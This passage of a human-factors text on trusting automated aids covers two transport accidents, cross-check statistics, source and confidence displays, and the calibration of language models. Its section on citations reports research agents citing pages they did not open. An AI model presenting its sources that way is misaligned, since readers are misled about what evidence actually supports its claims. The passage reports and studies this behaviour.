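The human checks were no more independent than the automatic one. The master, who commanded the ship, required his officers to plot hourly positions by hand, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. On the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on radar at about the time and place he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly, but he accepted it as the buoy because the GPS showed the ship on course. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer then told the master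 that he had seen the next buoy. He had not seen it, but had "checked the GPS and was on track". When the master visited the bridge at about 10 p.m., the chart, the radar map and the reports of both buoys agreed, but they all depended on the same faulty position.

Better evidence was available. The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from land stations and showed the correct position when the officers checked it after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and found the two positions about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because at a steady rate of drift the GPS position would have been about 14 miles wrong by 5 p.m. The depth alarm could have warned the crew up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero. Lookouts reported unexpected red lights and later blue and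 white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing about either. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. The ship could drift for a day without an alarm because of the system's design, but that doesn't excuse an officer who reported a buoy he had not seen.

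### Why agreement can prove so little

The failed cross-check is an example of a general statistical problem. Suppose two instruments measure the same thing. Each has random errors that average zero, with variance σ² (the average squared error), and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the two errors is σ² + σ² + 2ρσ². Averaging halves the sum, which divides its variance by four, so the average of the two readings has an error variance of

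σ²(1 + ρ)/2

A cross-check uses the difference between the readings, which has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5σ² | 2σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.75σ² | σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.95σ² | 0.2σ² |
| 1 | σ² | 0 |

Averaging two readings halves the variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the readings also shrinks as the correlation rises, so their agreement looks most convincing when the second reading adds least. Taking many more readings doesn't solve this, because the variance of an average of n readings is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, where σ² is the variance of one reading and ρ is the correlation between errors. This never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand readings are no better than two independent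 ones.

On the Royal Majesty, an alarm compared the GPS position with one calculated by dead reckoning. This was a sensible check while the GPS was working, because satellite positions and dead reckoning have largely separate errors. But when the GPS fell back to dead reckoning during the voyage, both positions had almost the same errors, just when the check was needed. An engineer who tested the alarm only with good satellite data would not have found this problem.

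The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no answers. If two sources are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right in 81 cases out of 100 and both wrong in one, so when they agree they are right about 99 percent of the time. If the second source copies the first, they always agree but are still right only 90 percent of the time.

People seem to have some sense that advice is less useful when it overlaps with what they already know. In *Normative or Confirmative*, Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues asked 481 participants to classify items using information they already had, with the option of buying advice from a decision aid. Participants bought the advice more often when it was not correlated with their existing information, and correlated information reduced their performance. The effect of correlation on performance and trust depended on how well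 the aid could tell the categories apart. Ben Yaakov and colleagues recommend placing sensors in different positions so that they capture independent data.

This preference for independent information can help only operators who can tell which information is independent. The Royal Majesty's officers would have had to know that the receiver had a fallback, and that the fallback was in use and shared two inputs with the autopilot.

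### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. Unlike the Royal Majesty's autopilot, the aircraft's automation had two separate readings, only one of them correct, and the pilots didn't know which one controlled the engines.

The readings came from two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 feet, as if the aircraft were already on the ground. The system treated this as a valid reading, so the captain's display showed it in the normal colour with no warning. The right altimeter was working properly and was sending its readings to the autopilot that was flying the aircraft.

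Dekker (2009) argued in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch Safety Board, that the crew had good reason to think this arrangement protected them. They had noticed a problem with the left altimeter earlier, and their training suggested that the problem would not matter if they used the autopilot on the right. But the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, took its height reading from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention this.

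As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the reading of −8 feet put the autothrottle into a mode meant for the last moments of a landing. In this mode, the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle and keeps it there. The cockpit display showed "RETARD". Dekker points out that the same word stood for a mode used in ordinary descents, after which the autothrottle still protects the aircraft from flying too slowly. Nothing else on the autothrottle display distinguished the two modes. At this point the display should have read "MCP SPD", for the speed selected on the control panel. A pilot who knew the system very well might have noticed that neither "RETARD" mode was normal here, but the first officer was on only his 17th flight leg in a 737.

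For the next 70 seconds the aircraft did what the crew wanted. Air traffic control had brought it in close to the runway and above the normal descent path, so it needed to lose height and speed. The engines should then have powered up again, but they stayed at idle. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path, and the aircraft kept slowing while the crew worked through the landing checklist. At 460 feet the control column began to shake, warning of a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

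The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over at that moment and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. By the time someone pushed them fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

The Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), agrees with Dekker that the crew could not have known how the left altimeter affected the autothrottle. But Dekker says that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, while the board says that it would have switched to the right one if the system had recognized the left one as faulty. On this flight the autothrottle used the left altimeter either way, but in the board's version a backup existed and failed because the bad reading was marked as valid.

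The board was also more critical of the crew. The airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. They then failed to monitor their airspeed and carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. Dekker found no persuasive basis for calling the approach rushed. He stressed that the crew had to notice that the engines had not powered up, and that people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen. He also criticized the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which in effect told pilots to watch their instruments more closely.

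Both accounts can be right. The pilots could have seen on their displays that the airspeed was too low without knowing anything about altimeters. But Skitka's students also had accurate gauges and often failed to look at them, so it would be unwise to rely mainly on closer watching to protect against a mislabelled source.

The false label also kept the fault from becoming known. Dekker reports that a pilot on an earlier flight of the same aircraft had the same problem and switched to manual control, but didn't report it because no warning had appeared. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that crews had not reported most such problems, and that Boeing might have reconsidered the risk sooner if it had received more reports.

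### Labels, quality marks, alerts and trails

Designers can show the source of data in several ways. A source label names the sensor or method in use. An age mark gives the time since the last good reading, and a quality mark shows whether the system has classed the data as valid. A disagreement alert warns that two sources differ. A provenance trail lets the operator follow a figure back through each calculation to the original measurements. The table applies each of these to the two accidents.

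| Display | Royal Majesty | Flight 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | "Dead reckoning" on the console would have revealed the fallback | "Left altimeter" beside the autothrottle mode would have shown that the fault mattered |
| Age mark | Last satellite position more than a day old | No help, because the false readings were new |
| Quality mark | Receiver sent "invalid", but the autopilot did not read it | No help, because the system marked the reading valid |
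| Disagreement alert | GPS against Loran-C | Left altimeter against right |
| Provenance trail | Both compared positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log | Autopilot and autothrottle used different altimeters |

Quality marks are the weakest of these in the second accident because they depend on the equipment detecting its own faults. The green, yellow and red display that Chen and colleagues described has the same weakness if a faulty sensor reports that it is healthy. A disagreement alert works without identifying the fault, but the sources must be independent. It also can't show which of two sources is wrong, although a height of −8 feet on an aircraft that is plainly in the air leaves little doubt.

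The Boeing 737 already had an alert called "ALT DISAGREE", but it covered only the barometric altimeters, which measure height from air pressure. From 2006, some new 737s had software that allowed the landing mode only if the two radio altimeters agreed within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software because they had a different make of autothrottle. In tests after the accident, the Dutch Safety Board found that the software could not always prevent the unwanted mode.

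The size of the disagreement that triggers an alert also matters. Near Bermuda, officers expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to differ by up to a mile, so an alert set at 200 metres would have sounded constantly, and officers would have learned to ignore it. A one-mile limit would have avoided most false alarms. At a drift of half a knot, it would still have caught the error in about four hours, even if a one-mile error in the Loran-C position had hidden the drift at first.

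The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping asked for several independent position receivers, alerts for invalid data and for large differences between receivers, and alarms that continue until someone silences them. The shipping company had already found a simpler fix, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) to shipping organizations. The company replaced the receiver with one that could not do dead reckoning and sent blank positions when it lost the satellites. The ship lost dead reckoning as a fallback, but blank positions should immediately set off the autopilot's alarm and alert the crew to the failure.

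Showing operators more about a system does not guarantee that they will recognize bad data. In *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation*, Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues (2017) had pilots use a system that gathered information and suggested plans. The pilots struggled to detect poor information even when the display revealed a lot about the automation. When information was missing and they reported a high workload, they tended to choose the system's top plan even though it was not the best. Poor information lowered their trust, but a more revealing display made up for the loss. That is a problem if the display did not also help them find the faults, because it led them to trust bad data more.

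Another limitation of provenance trails is that someone has to follow them. *Check the box!*, a study of an imperfect aid for choosing job candidates, reports correlations of 0.42 and 0.36 between decision quality and the number of pages participants opened at the second level of detail. At the third level, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.22. Opening pages may have improved the decisions, but careful people may also open more pages and decide better.

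### Citations in language-model answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on language models, often search the web and attach links to their answers. Each link is a one-step provenance trail from a claim to the page that is supposed to support it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, compared nine systems in July 2025. All nine placed links within the text, and seven let users hover over a link for a preview. DeepSeek averaged 2.1 references per answer and ChatGPT 9.5. Claude gave exactly 10 every time, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting. If so, readers could not judge how much evidence there was from the number of references Claude gave.

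A reference can fail because its page doesn't exist, is about something else, or is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. The last problem is the hardest to spot. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports. Their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest part of their citations. Accuracy fell further when the models searched more, while the links looked as good as before.

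Estimates of how often cited pages support the claims vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two benchmarks. On the 2025 benchmark, which has 100 PhD-level research tasks, the rate ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On the 2026 benchmark, which is based on questions from real users, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The benchmarks used different tasks and scoring rules, so the lower score doesn't mean that citations got worse.

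A model may make unsupported claims because it has not seen enough of the page it cites. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that can run on a personal device. When the model saw more of the sources it had found, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 45 to 58 percent. Seeing more text helped even when the researchers gave the model the correct sources, raising the share from 37 to 58 percent.

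Larger systems often cite pages without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 opened 0.2 to 2.3 percent of the pages it cited, depending on the set of questions, and Sonnet 5 opened 1.1 to 3.5 percent. Of two models that used OpenAI's search tool, Luna opened 9 to 19 percent and Sol opened 16 to 30 percent. Search results can include text from the pages, so the models may have read parts of pages they didn't open. That text is encrypted, so the researchers could not tell how much of it the models received, and a reader who sees only a link can't tell either.

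Citations can also leave out pages that a model opened. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), each additional page a model opened was associated with only 0.19 to 0.45 additional citations. Some of the uncited pages were probably useless, but others may have shaped the answer.

Few people open the sources cited in AI answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked volunteers' browsing in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, only 1 percent of visits led to a click on one of its cited sources. Many of these people probably wanted a quick answer and had little reason to check it. But Ouyang and Narechania found low rates even when they asked 12 students to judge whether answers were accurate. Students clicked on about 12 percent of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22 percent,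 and no other system did better. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The study was small, and mouse tracking can't detect people reading a web address without hovering over it.

Opening one or two links is a weak check. Suppose an answer has ten cited claims, of which two are unsupported. A reader who opens one link at random has a 20 percent chance of finding an unsupported claim, and one who opens three has a 53 percent chance. The reader must open seven to have at least a 90 percent chance. Readers could do better by checking the claims that seem doubtful or matter most, if they can tell which those are.

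There is little evidence that people check sources more when an answer is worse. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) examined real use of Asta, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. Users were slightly more likely to click on citations in reports that a language model had rated as good. The correlation was 0.026, which accounts for less than a tenth of a percent of the variation in clicking.

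Changing how sources are displayed can increase clicks without changing what people do with the sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in different ways. People clicked more, an average of 4.03 times, when the design hid the source details until they clicked. But the number of citations per essay was almost the same for every design, averaging between 5.4 and 5.5. The extra clicks may have occurred only because people had to click to see what the other designs showed from the start.

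Readers may also treat the number of citations as evidence in itself. *Search Arena* (2025) collected people's choices between pairs of answers from models with web search and found that people preferred answers with more citations. More sources make a claim more credible if they are independent. If ten pages all repeat one press release, they share nearly all the same errors, and the other nine add almost nothing to the first. Grouping the links by original source would show this overlap, which a plain list doesn't, but someone would first have to trace where each page got its information.

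Citations may still help people judge when to rely on an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited. If this happened because participants read the sources, the benefit will be much smaller in everyday searches, where almost nobody opens them.

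## Showing how likely the aid is to be right

Checking sources takes time that an operator may not have. A display can instead show an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right. The estimate may cover all the aid's cases (overall reliability), cases of one type (reliability under stated conditions), or only the current case (confidence information, which comes from the aid itself).

Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, uses a car navigation system to show that an aid's confidence can differ from its accuracy. The system's confidence might depend on how many satellites it is receiving, how strong the signals are and how old its maps are. With weak signals and old maps, its confidence would be low, but it may still choose the right road. High confidence in a wrong answer is more dangerous. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, the faulty altimeter's reading was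 classified as valid, so a confidence figure based on that classification would have stayed high.

Telling operators how reliable an aid is under particular conditions helps only if they act when those conditions change. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people inspect roads for potholes with a drone that could do so automatically. In bad weather, an indicator showed that automatic inspection had become much less reliable, and participants would have done better inspecting manually. Those who had only the indicator kept relying on automatic inspection. Other groups also received a prompt when their choices suggested too much trust, and they were better at telling potholes from intact road in the bad weather. Their overall accuracy was also higher, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

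### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the aid is right. For example, the aid should be right in 80 percent of the cases marked 80 percent. The figures discriminate if they are higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong. The table uses three invented aids to show that figures can have one property without the other. Each aid is right 90 percent of the time in half of its cases and 60 percent of the time in the other half, so each is 75 percent reliable overall.

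| Aid | Figure shown for the 90% half | Figure shown for the 60% half | Calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| Inflated | 99% | 95% | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.230 |
| Accurate | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the figure shown and the actual rate of being right. Researchers usually estimate it by grouping cases with similar figures, and call the result expected calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A lower score is better, and it reflects both calibration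 and discrimination.

With enough feedback, an operator could learn that "95 percent" on the inflated aid means 60 percent. The constant aid's figure, though perfectly calibrated, doesn't help the operator tell which advice to doubt.

### Pilots and ice

The best-known evidence for confidence displays comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price gives as 70 percent. The others saw the aid's confidence on the current approach and the previous four.

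Pilots with the confidence display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, pilots without the display made twice as many errors and were more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have.

The display also encouraged pilots to reject all low-confidence advice. Tatasciore and colleagues write that pilots commonly reported doing this. The crude rule usually worked, because the aid was right in only 25 percent of low-confidence cases, compared with 89 percent of high-confidence ones. But pilots who followed it also rejected the quarter of low-confidence advice that was correct.

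Every pilot in both groups missed an equipment failure that the experimenters had added to each session. Price notes that this leaves open whether the confidence display took attention away from other instruments, because neither group could have done worse.

### Combining confidence with other evidence

Bayes' rule shows when a confidence figure should change a decision. The operator divides the chance that the advice is right by the chance that it is wrong to get the odds, then multiplies the odds by the strength of their own evidence. A confidence of 60 percent gives odds of 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and 90 percent gives odds of 9.

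Suppose an operator notices something that is four times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong as when it is right. The operator then divides by 4 the odds that the advice is right.

| Confidence shown | Odds from confidence | Choice on confidence alone | Odds after 4:1 evidence against | Chance the advice is right | Choice after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Accept | 2.25 | 69% | Accept |
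| 60% | 1.5 | Accept | 0.375 | 27% | Reject |
| 25% | 0.33 | Reject | 0.083 | 8% | Reject |

An operator with no other evidence should accept advice that is either 60 or 90 percent likely to be right, so telling them which figure applies does not change their decision. It matters only if they have evidence against the advice that is stronger than 1.5:1 and weaker than 9:1. A figure of 25 percent justifies rejecting the advice if there is no other evidence, but a pilot with 4:1 evidence in favour of the advice should still accept it, because the combined odds that it is right are 1.33:1.

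These calculations assume that both kinds of error are equally serious and that the operator's evidence is independent of whatever determined the confidence figure. If the figure is low because a sensor has failed, an operator who notices the failure and trusts the advice even less because of it is counting the same fact twice.

### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

In the 2024 experiment, the Recommender labelled half its advice in each block of 100 missions "highly confident" and the other half "somewhat confident". The "highly confident" advice was correct 90 percent of the time (45 of 50 recommendations), and the "somewhat confident" advice was correct 60 percent of the time (30 of 50). During training, participants learned which percentage each label stood for. Sixty-seven participants saw the labels and 64 did not. Everyone completed one block with the low-transparency display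 and one with the high-transparency display.

| Display | Confidence labels | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | No | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Low transparency | Yes | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| High transparency | No | 0.91 | 0.73 | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| High transparency | Yes | 0.91 | 0.73 | 2.13 | −0.39 |

The high-transparency display raised d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 on average, entirely by helping participants accept more correct advice. Participants also made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload with this display. The labels had no significant overall effect on any of these measures or on trust.

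Participants responded to the labels. When the advice was "highly confident", they accepted 91 percent of correct recommendations and rejected 64 percent of wrong ones. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87 percent and rejected 74 percent. Correct decisions took 10.3 seconds with the high-confidence label and 12.0 seconds with the other. The experimenters assigned the labels to missions at random within the fixed proportions, so harder missions are unlikely to explain the differences. The high-confidence label made people readier to agree (c moved from −0.23 to −0.53) but no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ was about the same for both labels, at 1.87 and 1.80).

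Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the labels worked best with the high-transparency display. They had expected this result because participants would know from a low-confidence label when to examine the Recommender's calculations.

Participants adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. At their level of sensitivity, the value of c that gives the most correct decisions is about −0.22 for "somewhat confident" advice, which is right 60 percent of the time, and −1.2 for "highly confident" advice, which is right 90 percent of the time. Participants were close to the best value for the first but far too sceptical of the second. Their hit and correct rejection rates imply that they got about 88 percent of the "highly confident" missions right, whereas they would have got 90 percent right by accepting all of that advice without looking at the map.

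The labels also could not have helped much. For a participant with a d′ of 2 who always sets the best possible threshold, perfect use of the labels would raise correct decisions from about 87 to 89 percent, and d′ over all missions from 2.0 to about 2.2. The standard error of the difference in d′ between the two groups was about 0.15, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, though it is good evidence against a large benefit in this task.

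McGuirl and Sarter's display was easier to use well. Its low-confidence advice was usually wrong, so pilots could benefit from the display without weighing any evidence of their own.

### Graded cues and models of combined judgement

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested whether a finer scale is better than two labels. Participants judged whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with the main colour filling about 52 percent of the area. They sometimes had help from an aid that they knew was right 93 percent of the time. The aid named only the colour in one experiment, and in the other two it also rated the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14".

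The ratings contained a lot of information, but participants learned only that higher ratings were more likely to be correct. The way the experimenters generated the ratings implies that a rating of r corresponds to odds of e³ʳ to 1. A rating of 0.3 means odds of about 2.5 to 1, which fairly modest contrary evidence should outweigh, and a rating of 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1.

The aid raised sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the experiment without them. The ratings therefore made no detectable difference, even when participants earned points for correct answers.

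To find out how well people were using the aid, Bartlett and McCarley compared their performance with seven ways of combining two judgements. The best is to average the evidence from both, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge. If the two make independent errors, this produces a combined sensitivity of

d′ = √(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ²)

where p is the person and a is the aid. The participants had a d′ of about 2 on their own and the aid had a d′ of 3, so the best possible result was about 3.6. They actually reached about 2.6.

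| Way of combining the judgements | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Average the evidence with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Require less evidence for the colour the aid names, by the ideal amount | 0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either judge does | 0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the better judge | 0.29 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | 0.11 |
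| Toss a coin when the judges disagree | −0.27 |

Like the students who sorted products in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, participants would have done better by copying the aid every time. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who sides with the aid in a random 93 percent of disagreements. They probably weren't using that strategy, because someone who did would show a much stronger tendency to agree with the aid. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that participants required less evidence to choose the colour the aid named, but didn't adjust their thresholds enough. On this account, the thresholds moved about half as far as they should have, much like those of the vehicle-task participants with "highly confident" advice. A model in which each person gives way to the aid at their own fixed rate fitted the data about as well.

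The ratings may have failed because people did not know what "2.14" meant. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tried likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, verbal expressions, and words combined with a visual scale. Performance was similar with all four formats and well below the ideal. Price found much the same in a more everyday task, choosing a prescription drug plan. None of the confidence displays, which included numbers, charts, colours and faces, improved trust or decisions compared with no display.

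People can appear to follow confidence figures closely while using them badly. In Spain and Bliss (2009), *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, 41 students searched radar images for targets. An aid gave a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance that a target was present, and these figures were accurate. With clear images, students reported a target about 34, 52 and 77 percent of the time, which Spain and Bliss describe as calibrating compliance to the aid's confidence. But the false alarm rate rose from 26 percent at the lowest confidence to 63 percent at the highest, compared with 36 percent without the aid. These averages imply that students judged about 70 percent of images correctly when the aid's figure was 75 percent, whereas reporting a target every time would have made them right 75 percent of the time. With poor images, students also accepted more of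 the aid's confident reports when told it was an advanced system than when told it was obsolete.

### Graded alarms

Confidence information is more promising for alarms, because most alarms sound too often for the operator to treat them all alike. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has levels such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high".

The alarm described earlier sounded in 590 of 10,000 cases, and only 95 of those 590 were dangerous, so it was right 16 percent of the time. Suppose a stricter threshold splits these into 100 urgent alarms, of which 60 are real, and 490 cautions, of which 35 are real. An urgent alarm is then right 60 percent of the time and a caution 7 percent. The operator can deal with urgent alarms first instead of treating all 590 alarms alike. But an operator who learns to ignore cautions will miss 35 dangerous cases.

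The experimental results conflict. Bartlett and McCarley list several studies in which people did better with graded cues, including one with four alarm levels and another in which an aid ranked likely target locations on a five-level scale. They cite two others that found no such benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one of those two, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, as evidence in favour of graded alarms, so reviewers of this small literature disagree about its findings.

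Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that grading helps when a second task leaves people less time to check the advice. This is plausible, since someone who can't check has to rely on the label. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), the other study on Bartlett and McCarley's list of failures, is some evidence against it. Its student pilots watched for conflicts with other aircraft while also doing a tracking task that resembled flying. A lack of time may be necessary for graded alarms to help, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

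Probabilities may also help when operators have little evidence of their own, as with weather they have not yet reached. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020) tested a display of weather hazards along a flight path. The Brier score of operators' judgements was 41 percent lower with a highly accurate version than without the tool, but only 7 percent lower with a version closer to current forecasting. Even with the more accurate version, operators were much less well calibrated than the tool.

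### Confidence figures from machine-learning models

Designers of machine-learning systems can display two of these estimates side by side. One is stated accuracy, the share of test cases held back from training that the model got right. This is an overall figure, and it applies to new cases only if they resemble the test cases. The other is the confidence figure that many models produce for each output.

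A model's stated accuracy and its confidence in a prediction both affect what people do. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews experiments in which people agreed more often with models that had high stated accuracy, although one study of loan decisions found no such effect. People also agree more with high-confidence predictions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether an answer was correct, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

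Language models can provide confidence information in two ways. While generating text, a model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and developers can derive a confidence figure from these probabilities, though many commercial services don't give access to them. The other way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words such as "probably". Such words are as vague as "reasonably reliable" was in the vehicle task. Numbers look more exact, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that they may partly reflect how the prompt is worded.

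The confidence a language model states in writing is informative but often too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most released in 2024 or 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88 percent, but their average accuracy was 79 percent. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones.

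One of their tests varied difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. The model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities came from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent, but the real chance was 9.6 percent. Across all ranges, models that worked through a problem before answering were well calibrated on average, with a confidence of 53.5 percent and a score of 54.2 percent. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5 percent and a score of 52.8 percent.

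ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25 percent would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score equals Opus's to three decimal places, and a Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. The five models that did worse than guessing are better evidence that accuracy and good confidence estimates can come apart.

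Models that report the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98 percent on questions about charts, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 84 percent. Fable 5 was also right 97 percent of the time, but its average confidence was only 89 percent. Accuracy also varies with the conditions. In a separate test on financial documents, Gemini's accuracy fell from 85 percent when it had only the relevant files to 68 percent when it had to find them among others. An operator who has learned how accurate one model is when it reports 98 percent confidence could easily misjudge the same figure from another model or on another task.

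*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows how much discrimination and calibration can differ in mathematical research. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to solve. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, they compared its estimates with the results for the remaining 87.

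| Stated chance of solving the problem | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The estimates implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine, so a mathematician who took the percentages literally would have been badly misled. The AUROC was 0.71, about the same as for the Recommender's labels. Problems with a stated chance of at least 75 percent were more than three times as likely to be solved as the rest, so the estimates were still useful for choosing where to start. The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because a problem was more likely to make the list if the model had overestimated its chances.

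### How people respond to a model's confidence

Recent experiments with machine-learning systems produced results much like those of the vehicle task. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications. High system confidence made participants rely more on the system and reduced their mental effort. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to these ratings.

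Hedged wording also affects how much users rely on an aid. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making their decisions more accurate. Users became more cautious about both correct and wrong answers.

Telling people a system's overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will use good advice either. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own. After seeing answers from a system they knew had been about 76 percent accurate, they reached only 49.8 percent. If the system performed as well as before, they could have scored far higher by adopting all its answers.

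Showing confidence for each case is also of limited use when people and models find the same cases hard. Zhang and colleagues found that people followed high-confidence predictions more often but made no better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* attributes this to people struggling with the same cases in which the system had low confidence. Under Bayes' rule, low system confidence meant that people should rely more on their own evidence, but in those cases their evidence was weak.

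Operators in that position need more evidence about the case itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners. The partner's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent.

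## Showing the rule by which the aid judges

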